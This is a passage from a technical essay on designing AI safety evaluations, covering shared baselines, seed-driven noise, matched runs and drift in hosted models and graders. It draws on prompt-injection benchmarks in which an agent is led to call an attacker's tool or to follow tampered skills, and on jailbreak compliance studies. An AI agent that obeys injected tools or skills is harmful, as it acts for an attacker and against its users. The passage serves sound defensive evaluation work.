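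Sharing the baseline also saves less when attacks stop at the first success, because the baseline takes fewer tries to break than a mitigated model. Suppose an attacker has up to 75 tries per request, and each try succeeds 20% of the time against the baseline and 1% of the time against a mitigated model. The attacker makes an average of five tries per request against the baseline and 53 against the mitigated model, so sharing the baseline saves only about 8% of the tries.

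Running a cheap baseline many times per item recovers part of the saving, though. If mitigated answers cost 20 times as much as baseline answers and ω² = 1, the best shared design has nine or ten baseline answers per item, while the best design with own controls has three. Sharing then saves 17% at equal precision instead of 4%. Most of the saving comes from the mitigated arms, which can answer fewer items because the baseline is measured so precisely.

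Medical researchers make similar adjustments. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) mentions a trial that assigned mechanical chest-compression devices for cardiac arrest to fewer than half of the ambulances. In another trial, the researchers could train and support only 26 teachers, so they assigned 26 villages to the programme.

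### What the saving is worth in practice

A short safety prompt adds little to the price of an answer, so a team testing nine of them saves close to 44% of its budget by sharing one baseline. The dollar amount depends on the test. According to the Hugging Face article, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about 40,000 dollars on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or 1.84 dollars each. At that price, the team would spend about 13,300 dollars with a separate baseline for each prompt and 7,400 with a shared one.

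The most expensive tests involve long research tasks. One run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 including grading. Nine comparisons would cost $171,000 if each had its own baseline and $95,000 if they shared one. But with only 20 papers, the floor of ω²/n is high, so the money saved would probably be better spent on more papers than on more runs of the same ones.

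According to the same article, running only agent tasks of medium difficulty cuts the evaluation cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while keeping the ranking of the agents. A team can combine this with sharing one baseline, which cuts the cost by a factor of 1.8 for nine mitigations. Even if the task selection preserves rankings, it may change the measured size of a mitigation's effect, so the team should choose the tasks before it sees any results.

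If the nine mitigations are fine-tunes that cost 500 dollars each to train, and one pass through the items costs 40 dollars, sharing the baseline reduces the total cost only from 5,220 dollars to 4,900, a saving of 6%.

The saving is much larger if the team has to train the baseline too. To measure the effect of some safety examples in the training data, for instance, it needs a model with the same training but without those examples. A baseline then costs as much as a mitigation, and sharing it reduces the number of models to train from 18 to 10. The Hugging Face article reports that testing a new design on The Well, a benchmark of physics simulations, takes 80 training runs and costs about 2,400 dollars in total. If each of the 18 models cost that much, sharing would save the team 19,200 of 43,200 dollars.

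If the team already has baseline answers to the same items, testing nine mitigations takes nine new passes instead of ten. Reusing stored answers therefore saves little for a team that tests all its mitigations at once. It halves the number of passes for a team that tests one new mitigation at a time, because each test would otherwise need its own baseline run.

The stored results must include the score on every item, or the team cannot pair them. In the example, keeping only last month's average would lose as much precision as discarding more than half of the requests. The Hugging Face article argues that evaluators should publish item-level results in a common format, so that others can spend their money on new tests.

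Even an unlimited archive of baseline answers reduces V by at most one half if ω² = 0, one third if ω² = 1 and one fifth if ω² = 3.

**Human participants.** Some safety questions require people, and the calculation is then almost the same as for a clinical trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions and received hourly pay. The control group took as much time as the other group, and participants could not start again in the other group because they could not unlearn the techniques.

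Hong and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed about 75 people per arm. With groups of that size, a similar study testing four safeguards against one unprotected model would need 600 people if each safeguard had its own control group, or 375 if all four shared one. Making the shared control group twice the size of each treatment group, as the √K rule recommends for four treatments, would reduce the total to about 338 with the same precision. At 148 hours per person, even the shared design with equal groups would save more than 33,000 hours of participants' time.

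The researchers might do better to keep the 600 people and enlarge the groups. About 6% of the participants in the original study completed the main series of tasks, far fewer than expected, and the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) compared four ways of protecting people from manipulative chatbots against one shared control group. The protections were advance training or warnings during the conversation, each with or without a step that made participants stop and write something. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the four protections or to the unprotected control group, so they needed five groups instead of the eight that separate controls would have required. Only the warnings without the writing step significantly changed how often people went along with the chatbot.

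Each participant in that study completed two tasks. If the tasks are the items, n is 2, and recruiting more people cannot reduce the uncertainty about how the warnings would work in other conversations. Adding tasks would reduce it, and all five groups could use the new tasks.

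## Whether one run of the baseline is enough

The calculations so far allow for related items, but they assume that the noise in each answer is independent of the noise in the others. This can be false within a single run, because a random seed that the test software draws at the start, or the machine that serves the model, can shift many answers in the same direction. A team that runs its baseline once may therefore measure it too high or too low across hundreds of items, and with a shared control that error enters all nine comparisons.

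### Why more items do not help

Suppose every run adds a random shift to its average score, and the shift has variance b². If a mitigation has Rₜ independent runs, the baseline has R₀, and V is the variance from items and answers, a comparison has variance

V + b²(1/Rₜ + 1/R₀).

More items make V smaller, but only more runs reduce the second term, because all the items in a run share that run's shift.

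The next table gives the result for nine mitigations, one shared baseline and a b of 1.6 points, which is close to the value for one of the AI agents discussed below. The requests are like the six in the earlier example, with one answer per request from each arm.

| Design | Answers in total | Error from items and answers (points) | Error from runs (points) | Smallest significant drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
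| 400 requests, one run per arm | 4,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 720 requests, one run per arm | 7,200 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 4,000 requests, one run per arm | 40,000 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 720 requests, six batches per arm | 7,200 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 3.8 |

In the last design, the team splits the requests into six batches of 120 and restarts the software with a new seed for each batch. It collects no more answers than in the second design, yet it can detect a smaller drop than a single run with 4,000 requests. Batches help only if a restart re-randomizes the source of the noise. They would average out the effect of a software seed, but not chance variation from training that is fixed in the model's weights.

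### A seed that changes the order of the tools

Bounite and Iklassov's study of agent security tests gives the most detailed evidence on this kind of noise. Most of the study concerns Agent Security Bench (ASB), the benchmark of 400 fixed cases mentioned at the start. Each case gives an agent a role, such as financial analyst, with two ordinary tools and a third tool that belongs to an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

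ASB's software stores tool names in a Python set, which has no fixed order. The order in which the agent receives them depends on the hash seed, a random number that Python draws at start-up unless the user sets it. Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open-weight models on servers configured to give the same output for the same input. Every verdict stayed the same when they repeated a run with the same seed, but changing only the seed changed 2.3% to 14.2% of verdicts on average, depending on the model, and up to 17% for Llama-3.1-8B.

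Most of these changes cancelled out in the overall attack success rate. Without any defence, Llama-3.1-8B's rate still varied by 5 points across five seeds, while the other models' rates varied by 1.5 to 2.5 points. For Gemma-3-27B, two seeds gave different verdicts on 7% of the cases but exactly the same success rate.

The tool order explains all of this variation. The verdict never changed in the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds happened to put a case's tools in the same order. It changed in 1,313 of the 15,331 comparisons where the order differed. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that lists its tools in a fixed order, changing the seed altered none of 397 verdicts.

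To test whether the cases shifted together, Bounite and Iklassov calculated how much the success rate would vary if the cases were independent. If two runs disagree on a share D of n cases, the variance of one run's rate should then be D/(2n). For Llama-3.1-8B, that gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points, but the observed standard deviation was 2.1. The extra variance corresponds to the b of 1.6 points in the table above. Averaged over the seven models, the variance was 1.7 times the prediction, and simulations with independent cases reached that ratio only 1.6% of the time. The figures for individual models are rough because each had only three to six seeds.

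The cases probably shift together because all 40 cases for a role share the same two ordinary tools. A seed that puts both tools early in the list will put the attacker's tool last in many of the 40 cases. If so, adding cases for the same ten roles would not remove the shift, but adding roles would.

### What the seed does to a measured defence

ASB's sandwich defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and by 1.8 points with another. Bounite and Iklassov note that ASB's original paper reports 39 effects of such defences, each from a single value with no measure of variation. In Bounite and Iklassov's own runs, changing only the seed made a difference of up to 5 points, and 32 of the 39 effects are no larger than that. The original paper used different models, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

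Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible, but another seed might have given a different one. Sorting the tools alphabetically is no better, because a fixed order can bias the result by more than a random order makes it vary. ASB's attacker tools all have capitalized names and its ordinary tools have lowercase names, so standard sorting puts the attacker's tool first. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate was 48.2% with the sorted list and 29.5% with the list reversed.

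The serving machine can also matter. Two copies of a model server with identical settings and the same seed differed on up to 116 of 397 InjecAgent verdicts. Answers from models behind a commercial interface also vary, and an identical rerun changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Setting the temperature to zero may not prevent this, since Larsen suspects that rounding differences on graphics processors (GPUs) caused some of the changed refusals at that setting.

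An entire run can also fail unnoticed. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests because of their format, and ASB reported an attack success rate of 0%. If this happened to a shared baseline, all nine mitigations would seem useless or harmful. Bounite and Iklassov recommend counting failed requests separately instead of treating them as blocked attacks.

They also propose a worst-case test for cases where developers could pick a favourable seed for their own defence. The evaluator runs both arms with two seeds and adds together the share of verdicts in each arm that change between seeds. The defence passes only if its effect exceeds that sum with both seeds. For the sandwich defence on Llama-3.1-8B, switching seeds changed 59 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it, so the effect would have to exceed 25.8 points. Only five of 18 combinations of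 model and defence passed, and in one of those five the defence made attacks more successful. The test gives a strong guarantee, but it is far too strict for a team that draws its seeds at random and wants to detect a 5-point drop.

### One run per arm or six

To remedy this, Bounite and Iklassov shuffle the tools separately for each case, using a secret key that the evaluator draws at random. With the same key, changing the hash seed no longer altered any verdict for any of the seven models. A new key still changes individual verdicts, but because each case has its own shuffle, the changes are no longer correlated across cases. The variance between runs fell to 0.9 times the prediction for independent cases. This is the batch design with one case per batch, and it turns run-level noise into ordinary answer noise.

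They then tested how small an effect an evaluator could detect. They took 12 undefended runs of Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own key, and repeatedly split them at random into two groups of six. In one group, they changed some successful attacks to failures to imitate a defence of known strength. The table gives the share of 2,000 trials in which each test detected the effect.

| Size of the planted effect | One run per arm | Six runs per arm |
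|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 12.8% | 74.5% |
| 3 points | 29.5% | 100% |
| 5 points | 69.2% | 100% |

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of repeated runs, because six runs per arm also collect six times as many answers. The separate shuffles had already removed the shared shift, so six times as many new cases would probably have worked about as well. If one seed were used for the whole run, new cases could not replace new runs.

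Single runs with a global seed also risk false positives. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated the experiment with ASB's original tool order and no planted effect, the single-run test still found an effect in 22% of trials for Llama-3.1-8B, though that figure comes from only a few pairs of seeds. Across all seven models, the test found a significant difference in three of 52 pairs of undefended runs, close to its nominal 5% false-positive rate. The excess noise is therefore a clear problem for some models, but perhaps a minor one for others.

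For small effects, Bounite and Iklassov suggest at least eight runs per arm. One run of the 400 cases takes 0.5 to 2.4 GPU-hours, so comparing one defence with a baseline at eight runs per arm takes 8 to 38. Comparing nine defences this way would take 40 to 192 GPU-hours with a shared baseline and 72 to 346 with separate baselines. The basic saving is 44%, the same as with single runs.

### Matched seeds

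If both arms use the same seeds, any shift that affects them equally disappears from the difference. This is the same idea as pairing answers by item. Let c be the correlation between the two arms' shifts when they share a seed. With R matched runs per arm, run-level noise adds

2b²(1 − c)/R

to the variance of the comparison, instead of 2b²/R.

Bounite and Iklassov's results show how much matching can change an estimate. In an early comparison, the defended runs of Llama-3.1-8B used six keys and the undefended runs used six others, and the sandwich defence seemed to lower the success rate by 3.2 points. With the same keys in both arms, the drop was 4.8 points. The first estimate was a third smaller because, by chance, the undefended model did 1.6 points worse under the defended runs' keys than under its own.

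They confirmed the result with eight new keys and a plan fixed in advance. The defence lowered the success rate under every key, by 3.5 to 6 points, with an average of 4.8. These eight differences have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The difference between two unmatched runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, if the defended runs vary as much as the undefended ones. Matching therefore cut the variance to about a quarter, which corresponds to a c of about 0.75. Because each case had its own shuffle, matching mostly cancelled the effect of tool order on single cases rather than a shift of the whole run.

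Using the same hash seed in both arms does not remove all the variation between runs. The first two estimates for the sandwich defence were 4.5 and 1.8 points, even though both came from runs matched in this way. A defence may work better with some tool orders than with others, and one matched run is not enough to measure how much its effect varies.

Matched seeds also work well with a shared baseline. If the server always gives the same output for the same input, all baseline runs with the same seed are identical, so the team loses nothing by sharing one baseline instead of running nine.

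The significance test for matched runs requires more runs when there are many mitigations. Bounite and Iklassov reverse the signs of the per-key differences in every possible combination and count how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. With eight keys, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁸, or 0.0078. That is low enough for one or two comparisons, but Holm's correction for nine comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0056, so the team would need nine keys. A t-test on the differences could work with fewer runs, but it assumes that the differences follow a bell curve.

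### Extra baseline runs have no partner

The √K rule applies to runs as well as to answers, as long as the runs are unmatched. With nine mitigations, two runs of each mitigation and six of the baseline give the same run-level noise as nine separate comparisons with three runs per arm. The shared design takes 24 runs instead of 54.

This conflicts with matching. If each mitigation has two runs and the baseline has six, four of the baseline runs use seeds that no mitigation has used. With R matched runs per mitigation and R₀ baseline runs in total, the run-level variance of a comparison of plain averages is

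b²(1/R + (1 − 2c)/R₀).

A larger R₀ reduces this variance only if c is below one half. Above one half, extra baseline runs increase it, because they dilute the matched baseline runs, whose shifts would have cancelled. If c is 0.75, tripling the number of baseline runs raises the run-level variance by two thirds. The team can avoid this increase by giving the matched runs more weight, but tripling the number of baseline runs then lowers the variance by only about 8%.

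When answers vary at random, the team can enlarge the control and keep it matched by collecting extra baseline answers within each matched run. If it needs three baseline answers per item, all three can use the same seed as the mitigation's answer. The extra answers reduce the baseline's answer noise, and the shift that both arms share still cancels. On a deterministic server, the extra answers would be identical, so arms of equal size are best and sharing saves the basic 44%.

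### Benchmarks built to limit run-level noise

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't have ASB's problem. It tests coding agents that use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and files. The user's request is harmless in all 155 cases, but someone has tampered with the skill or the files around it. A program then checks the agent's output for signs that the attack worked.

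Jin and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 three times on 60 cases, two from each of the benchmark's 30 categories, to see how stable the results were. The attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases, an average of 43.9% with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the overall result was reasonably robust.

That is a fair conclusion about the general level of risk, but a spread of 3.8 points is larger than the 2.1 points that Llama-3.1-8B showed on ASB. Answer noise alone could explain it, since that noise can reach 6.4 points with only 60 cases. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. By the usual formula, the true standard deviation could be as low as 2 points or well above 10. Results for parts of the benchmark varied more. Among the ten cases about data leaving its proper place, the attacks succeeded twice in the first run and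 six times in each of the other two.

With a defence that gave Codex written safety guidance, attacks succeeded in 18 of the same 60 cases, compared with a baseline figure of 25, a drop of 12 points. Against the baseline run with 29 successes, the drop would have been 18 points. Against the average of all three baseline runs, it is 14 points, or 3.2 standard errors. A t-test would require 4.3 for significance, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The defence probably works, but the size of its effect is uncertain, and repeating the run with the defence would help more than a fourth baseline run.

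*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 496 basic tasks, each starting in a fresh container, a sealed copy of the software environment with its own files, emails and accounts. Nothing an agent does in one task can affect the next. A new container also starts new processes, so a random seed left unset inside it would change from task to task, and its effects would average out over the benchmark. Fresh containers cannot average out the effects of anything the whole run shares, such as the agent software. Changing that software while keeping the model and tasks the same moved one model's overall score from 43.8 to 59.0 out of 100.

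Li and colleagues compared three add-on defences with one undefended baseline on each of five models. Two of the defences mostly raised the overall score by 2 to 8 points. A run-level shift of 1 or 2 points could not explain the largest gains, but other differences were much smaller. One defence lowered GLM-5's score from 61.6 to 60.8, which could easily be noise. Separate containers make a shared shift less likely, but a team still has to repeat some runs to measure the remaining noise.

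The baseline is the best arm to repeat for this purpose, because all nine comparisons can use the resulting estimate. If the baseline's results vary no more than D/(2n) predicts, the team can treat the noise as ordinary answer noise. This check needs more than two or three runs. Even with eight, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from two-thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate.

### One trained model or a training method

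If a team fine-tunes a model twice on the same data but shuffles the examples differently, it gets two slightly different models, and no amount of repeated testing removes that variation. The team only has to test the model it is about to release if it wants to know whether that model is safer than the baseline, but to claim that its training data makes models safer, it has to train several, because the first may have turned out unusually well.

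Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this variation in 150 small models with a billion parameters each. They used 25 collections of pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. For each collection, they took three models pretrained with different random seeds and gave two copies of each the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 harmful requests written as jailbreaks.

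With more than 64,000 answers per model, answer noise hardly mattered. Even so, a single model's average compliance rate typically differed by 3.4 points from the average for its data collection. That is about as large as the differences between collections, which had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Comparing one model from each of two collections put the collections in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged by their six-model averages. Using three pretrained models per collection reduced the typical error to 2 points.

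The choice of data explained 49% of the variation in compliance between models, the pretraining run 32%, and the order of the safety examples 19%. A team's fine-tunes usually start from the same pretrained model, so much of the variation from pretraining should cancel when the team subtracts the baseline. The variation from example order corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2 points per fine-tuned model. If larger models behave similarly, a team that trains each mitigation once cannot attribute a difference of less than about 4 points to its method, however many test items it uses. With three training seeds per mitigation, that limit falls to about 2.4 points.

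Chang and colleagues also found that models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same requests. After correction for answer noise, their compliance rates correlated at 0.984 across requests, compared with 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data. Pairing by item should therefore work very well for fine-tunes of one model. But results may not carry over to the next pretrained model. The most effective of 91 attack templates remained the most effective in 67% of cases when only the order of the safety examples changed, compared with 27% when the pretraining run changed.

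Other studies found that the effect of the training seed depends on the model and the measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five models fine-tuned in the same way except for the seed. The largest difference was in a small Llama model, whose harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning still made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the main conclusion did not depend on the seed. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two seeds differed by at most 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers but by up to 8 points in how often the model refused harmless requests. A team that measures both should choose the number of training seeds based on the noisier measure.

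### How many baselines to train

If every fine-tune started from the baseline model, as in Lowet and Kurzeja's study, the team doesn't need to train the baseline again, because the team is asking how each fine-tune changes that particular model, with the training history it has.

A team that claims its method works on models in general needs several pretrained models, each with its own baseline. It can still share each baseline among all the mitigations trained from that model. With nine mitigations and three pretrained models, sharing reduces the number of arms to test from 54 to 30.

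When the team has to train the baseline too, it should train several, because random variation in the training of a single baseline would affect all nine comparisons. An enlarged control makes sense here. Matching training seeds seems to cancel very little of this variation. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and after safety training the new versions resembled the original's only slightly more than models from other seeds did, with a correlation of about 0.84 compared with 0.81. Short fine-tunes from one starting model may have more in common, but adding baselines whose seeds match no mitigation run probably loses little.

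As with the test runs above, the √K rule reduces the number of models from 54 to 24. At the earlier price of 500 dollars per fine-tune, training would cost 12,000 dollars instead of 27,000.

*SafeEvo* (2026) uses a similarly enlarged control to test whether safety training works better on a selected part of a network than on random parts of the same size. It used four training seeds per condition and, for one Llama model, also 18 random controls. The worst of the four models trained on the selected part complied with 8.8% of 159 harmful requests, while the best of the 18 controls complied with 11.3%. If the choice of part made no difference, all four would do better than all 18 controls only once in 7,315 times.

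## Whether one baseline stays comparable for every mitigation

Repeated runs average out run-to-run noise, but they don't remove the effect of a lasting change that occurs between the baseline test and the test of a new mitigation. The stored baseline is then a non-concurrent control, and comparing the mitigation with it measures the combined effect of the change and the mitigation.

Suppose the baseline complied with 50% of the 400 requests in May, but would comply with only 45% after the provider updates the model in June. The team then tests a tenth mitigation, which has no effect and so also scores about 45%. Compared with the stored May figure, it appears to cut compliance by 5 points. This drop would be significant in 29% of unpaired comparisons with one answer per request, although a useless mitigation should pass only 2.5% of the time. Pairing by item raises the rate to 57%, and pairing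 with ten answers per request raises it to almost 100%, because these changes reduce the noise but not the bias. If the baseline had instead drifted up to 55%, a mitigation that really cut compliance by 5 points would have appeared to do nothing.

Two runs in the same week are concurrent only if nothing changed between them. If the team tests the baseline on Monday and the mitigation on Thursday, an update on Wednesday still confounds the comparison. Alternating between the baseline and the mitigation with each request prevents this.

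### Adjusting old results for drift

Outcomes drift in clinical trials too. In a depression trial, for example, patients on placebo may improve more once promising drugs join the trial, because they expect more. Statisticians can still use the earlier control patients if another treatment was in the trial both before and after the change, because they can estimate the drift from that treatment's results. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2021) works through the simplest case, in which treatment A is there from the start and treatment B joins later.

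The same method works for the team's mitigations. Suppose each figure below comes from 400 answers:

| Arm | Compliance in May | Compliance in June |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 45% |
| Mitigation A | 40% | 36% |
| Mitigation B | not yet available | 38% |

A's compliance fell by 4 points, so the method lowers the May baseline from 50% to 46%. It then averages this adjusted figure with the June baseline of 45%. The adjusted figure gets the weight

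w = (1/n₀₂) / (1/n₀₁ + 1/n₀₂ + 1/n_A₁ + 1/n_A₂),

where n₀₁ and n₀₂ are the baseline's answers in May and June, and n_A₁ and n_A₂ are A's. With equal numbers, w is one quarter, and the estimated June baseline is 45.25%. B therefore cuts compliance by about 7.3 points, compared with 7 points if the team uses the June baseline alone and 12 if it uses the May baseline without adjustment.

The variance of the baseline estimate falls by the fraction w, here 25%, which reduces the variance of the comparison by 12.5%. When A and the control have equal numbers in each period, w cannot exceed one half, however many old controls there are.

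In a trial, this gain requires no extra patients, because A's patients are enrolled anyway. An AI team would usually have to retest A in June just to measure the drift. If it used those 400 answers on the June baseline instead, the variance of the baseline estimate would fall by 50%, and the team would need no assumption about drift. Period adjustment is therefore worth using only if the team has another reason to retest A.

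### When drift differs between arms

*Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2024) applies the adjustment to any number of treatments, with a new period whenever one enters or leaves. The model assumes that drift is the same for all arms, constant within each period, and additive on the scale of the analysis. The second assumption matters least, because the 2021 paper proves that the estimate stays unbiased when outcomes change gradually within a period, as long as the other two assumptions hold.

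Those two assumptions can easily fail. In a vaccine trial, a new variant of the virus may weaken one vaccine more than another. In an AI evaluation, a mitigation that already blocks most requests has little room to improve. Suppose an update halves compliance in every arm, so that the baseline falls from 50% to 25% and mitigation A from 10% to 5%. The method would subtract A's 5-point fall from the May baseline and get 45%, when the true June figure is 25%. The weighted average would be 30%, and a useless mitigation B would seem to cut compliance by 5 points.

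Statisticians usually analyse yes-or-no outcomes on the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Applying A's change on that scale would give an estimate of 32% for the May baseline, which is closer but still too high. In simulations by Bofill Roig and colleagues, unequal drift raised the false-positive rate for a treatment added late from the intended 2.5% to more than 10% in the worst cases.

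A statistical model can let A drift differently from the baseline, but then A's results can no longer be used to estimate how the baseline has changed, and the old controls get no weight. Testing whether the two drifts are equal doesn't resolve this, because few trials are large enough to detect a modest difference.

A small bias can be worth accepting if it reduces noise. In the example with 400 independent answers per arm and period, the adjusted baseline estimate has a smaller average squared error than the June baseline alone if the two arms' drifts differ by less than 5 points. The adjusted estimate may suit a team screening many ideas, but it gives weak support to a claim that a mitigation works.

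Other methods give old controls less weight when they appear to differ from new ones. The simplest, test-then-pool, checks for a significant difference and combines the two groups if it finds none. With 400 unpaired answers in each group, it would miss a 5-point drift about 70% of the time. Bayesian methods reduce the old controls' weight gradually, and reduce it more when control results vary more between periods. Regulators remain cautious about using old controls. Of the 37 European and American guidelines that Bofill Roig and colleagues reviewed in 2022, 12 accepted external or non-concurrent controls for rare diseases, where patients are hard to find, and 30 raised the concern that such controls might not be comparable.

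### How a decision about one arm can bias the next

Period adjustment can give biased estimates even when nothing drifts. Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig (2025), in *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, studied trials in which investigators review treatment A just as treatment B joins, and drop A if it looks unpromising. This interim analysis of A biases the estimated effect of B.

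The bias comes from selecting which mitigations to retest. Suppose A has no effect, and the team retests it in June only if it scored better than the baseline in May. That happens mostly when, by chance, the baseline complied unusually often or A complied unusually rarely. The adjustment uses the May results only if the team retested A, so the May baseline it uses tends to look worse than it really was, which makes B look better than it is. If the team drops A, the adjustment uses only the June baseline, which introduces no opposite bias to offset the first case.

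Averaged over both cases, the bias in B's favour is

w × s × (φ(c_F − δ) − φ(c_E − δ)),

where s is the standard error of A's first comparison with the baseline, δ is A's true effect in standard errors, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The investigators drop A as unpromising if its result is below c_F standard errors, and stop testing it as already proven if the result is above c_E. Stopping for success pushes the bias in the opposite direction, so B can also look worse than it is.

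With the 400 answers per arm used above, the bias is 0.7 points when A has no effect but beat the baseline and the team retests it. If the team retests A only when it passes a threshold that an ineffective mitigation would pass one time in ten, the bias rises to 1.6 points. Such a threshold is realistic for a team that carries only its best mitigations forward.

Krotka and colleagues estimate the bias and subtract it. In their simulations, the best version of this correction kept the false positive rate close to the intended level and had more power than an analysis of concurrent controls alone, though the gain was notably smaller than in a trial with no interim analysis. They simulated the worst case, because if A were reviewed later, some of the old controls would be used whatever the decision. An AI team has simpler options. It can compare B with the June baseline alone, or decide before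 seeing any results which mitigation it will retest.

### Hosted models that change under the same name

A team that uses a model through a provider's interface may not know that it has changed. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers of an AI agent that adjusted its strategies after each verdict, and measured how strongly habits from one kind of task carried over to another. In May 2026 the measure averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong. Weeks later, in June, all eight repetitions gave exactly zero with the same procedure and the same dated model name.

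Liu blames an unannounced update, but the cause is uncertain. Both sets of results came through a proxy, a third-party service that passes requests to the model. When Liu repeated the experiment by another route on 27 June, the effect was back, at about 1. A software fault that kept the verdicts from reaching the agent could also explain the exact zeros in every repetition. Either cause could mislead a team with a stored baseline, because a mitigation that had no effect could have looked completely different in June from a baseline tested in May.

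Over longer periods, the old baseline may disappear. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from several providers how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, of four models tested in September 2025, providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the interface that the study used. The fourth kept its name, but the advantage it gave founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers' documents promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider did not keep to the promised period.

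All the models, including the successors of retired ones, favoured elite universities in every round of testing, but the size of the effect varied. If mitigations behave similarly, old results can help a team choose which ones to test first on a new model. They can't serve as the control, because measuring a mitigation's effect means comparing sizes, and those may differ on the new model. Once a provider retires the baseline model, the team has to measure a new baseline on its successor and retest the mitigations there. It can reuse prompts and filters but has to retrain any fine-tunes.

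### Graders that change

Many evaluations use a second language model to grade the answers, so scores can change with the grader even when the tested model stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same provider, as graders of 977 Portuguese student essays. The average score changed in every pair, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Two of the newer models were more lenient than their predecessors, and three were harsher.

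Checking whether a grader agrees with people on which essays are better would not reliably reveal such a change. All 12 models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, although the models' average scores differed by up to 219 points.

Sunkavalli found that grading the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. Comparing each version with human scores on 100 essays removed the 133-point shift on average, usually to within about 13 points, but disagreements about individual essays remained.

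Subtracting a constant from all the new scores may not be enough. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models were harsher than people mainly on the better essays, while on another set the pattern was reversed. A grader of harmful answers could have a similar problem. If a new version starts to count vague, partly helpful answers as refusals, measured compliance will fall most in the arm that gives the most such answers, so the drift will differ between arms.

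If an AI team has kept the text of the baseline answers, it can repair this kind of baseline completely by regrading them with the same version of the grader it uses for the new mitigation's answers. It doesn't have to run the baseline model again. For the 400 requests, that takes 400 extra gradings. If the team has kept only the scores, it has to collect new baseline answers unless the old grader is still available. A team can't rely on the old grader remaining available, because one of Sunkavalli's graders became unavailable during the study.

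### Pinning, checking and rerunning

The safest way to reuse a baseline is to pin everything that affects its scores: the model weights, software, settings and grader. A team can do this for a model it runs itself. With a hosted model, the team has only the provider's promise that a dated name will keep referring to the same version, and Facchini recommends that every response carry a record of the exact version that produced it.

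Pinning also makes drift easy to detect. If a server always gives the same output for the same input, any difference between an old answer and a new one means something has changed. If a change affects 10% of the answers, repeating 20 requests will reveal it 88% of the time.

Hosted models give varying answers even when nothing has changed, so the team has to look for a shift in the average. Repeating 50 requests like the six in the earlier example, with one answer each, would detect a 20-point drift nearly nine times in ten, but a 5-point drift only about one time in eight. Detecting a 5-point drift 80% of the time would take about 630 requests, more than the team has. A small check can catch a large change or a broken test, but passing it doesn't show that the baseline is still accurate to within a few points.

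A full rerun requires more evaluation, but it lets the team use the new results without deciding whether drift has occurred. The next table compares the options for nine mitigations that become ready one at a time, a month apart. Each mitigated model answers 400 requests once.

| Plan | Answers in total | Saving | Drift that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full baseline rerun for each mitigation | 7,200 | 0% | None between the arms, if they alternate |
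| Full rerun for each batch of three mitigations | 4,800 | 33% | None between the arms, if they alternate |
| One full run, then 50 requests a month | 4,400 | 39% | Several points or more |
| Pinned system, then 20 requests a month | 4,160 | 42% | Changes that affect few answers |

Testing in batches is often the best choice for a hosted model. It keeps three quarters of the basic 44% saving and uses only concurrent controls, but some mitigations have to wait up to two months. The monthly check saves only another 400 answers and leaves the team exposed to moderate drift. The check makes more sense when each answer is expensive and the team is looking for large effects. For example, at $1.84 per attempt, the rate from the agent leaderboard mentioned earlier, a full rerun of 400 tasks would cost $736 and a check on 50 would cost $92.

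If a check finds drift, the team should rerun the whole baseline before it tests anything else. It also has to retest any mitigation tested since the last clean check, because nobody knows which version of the model that test used.

### Controls that match the mitigation

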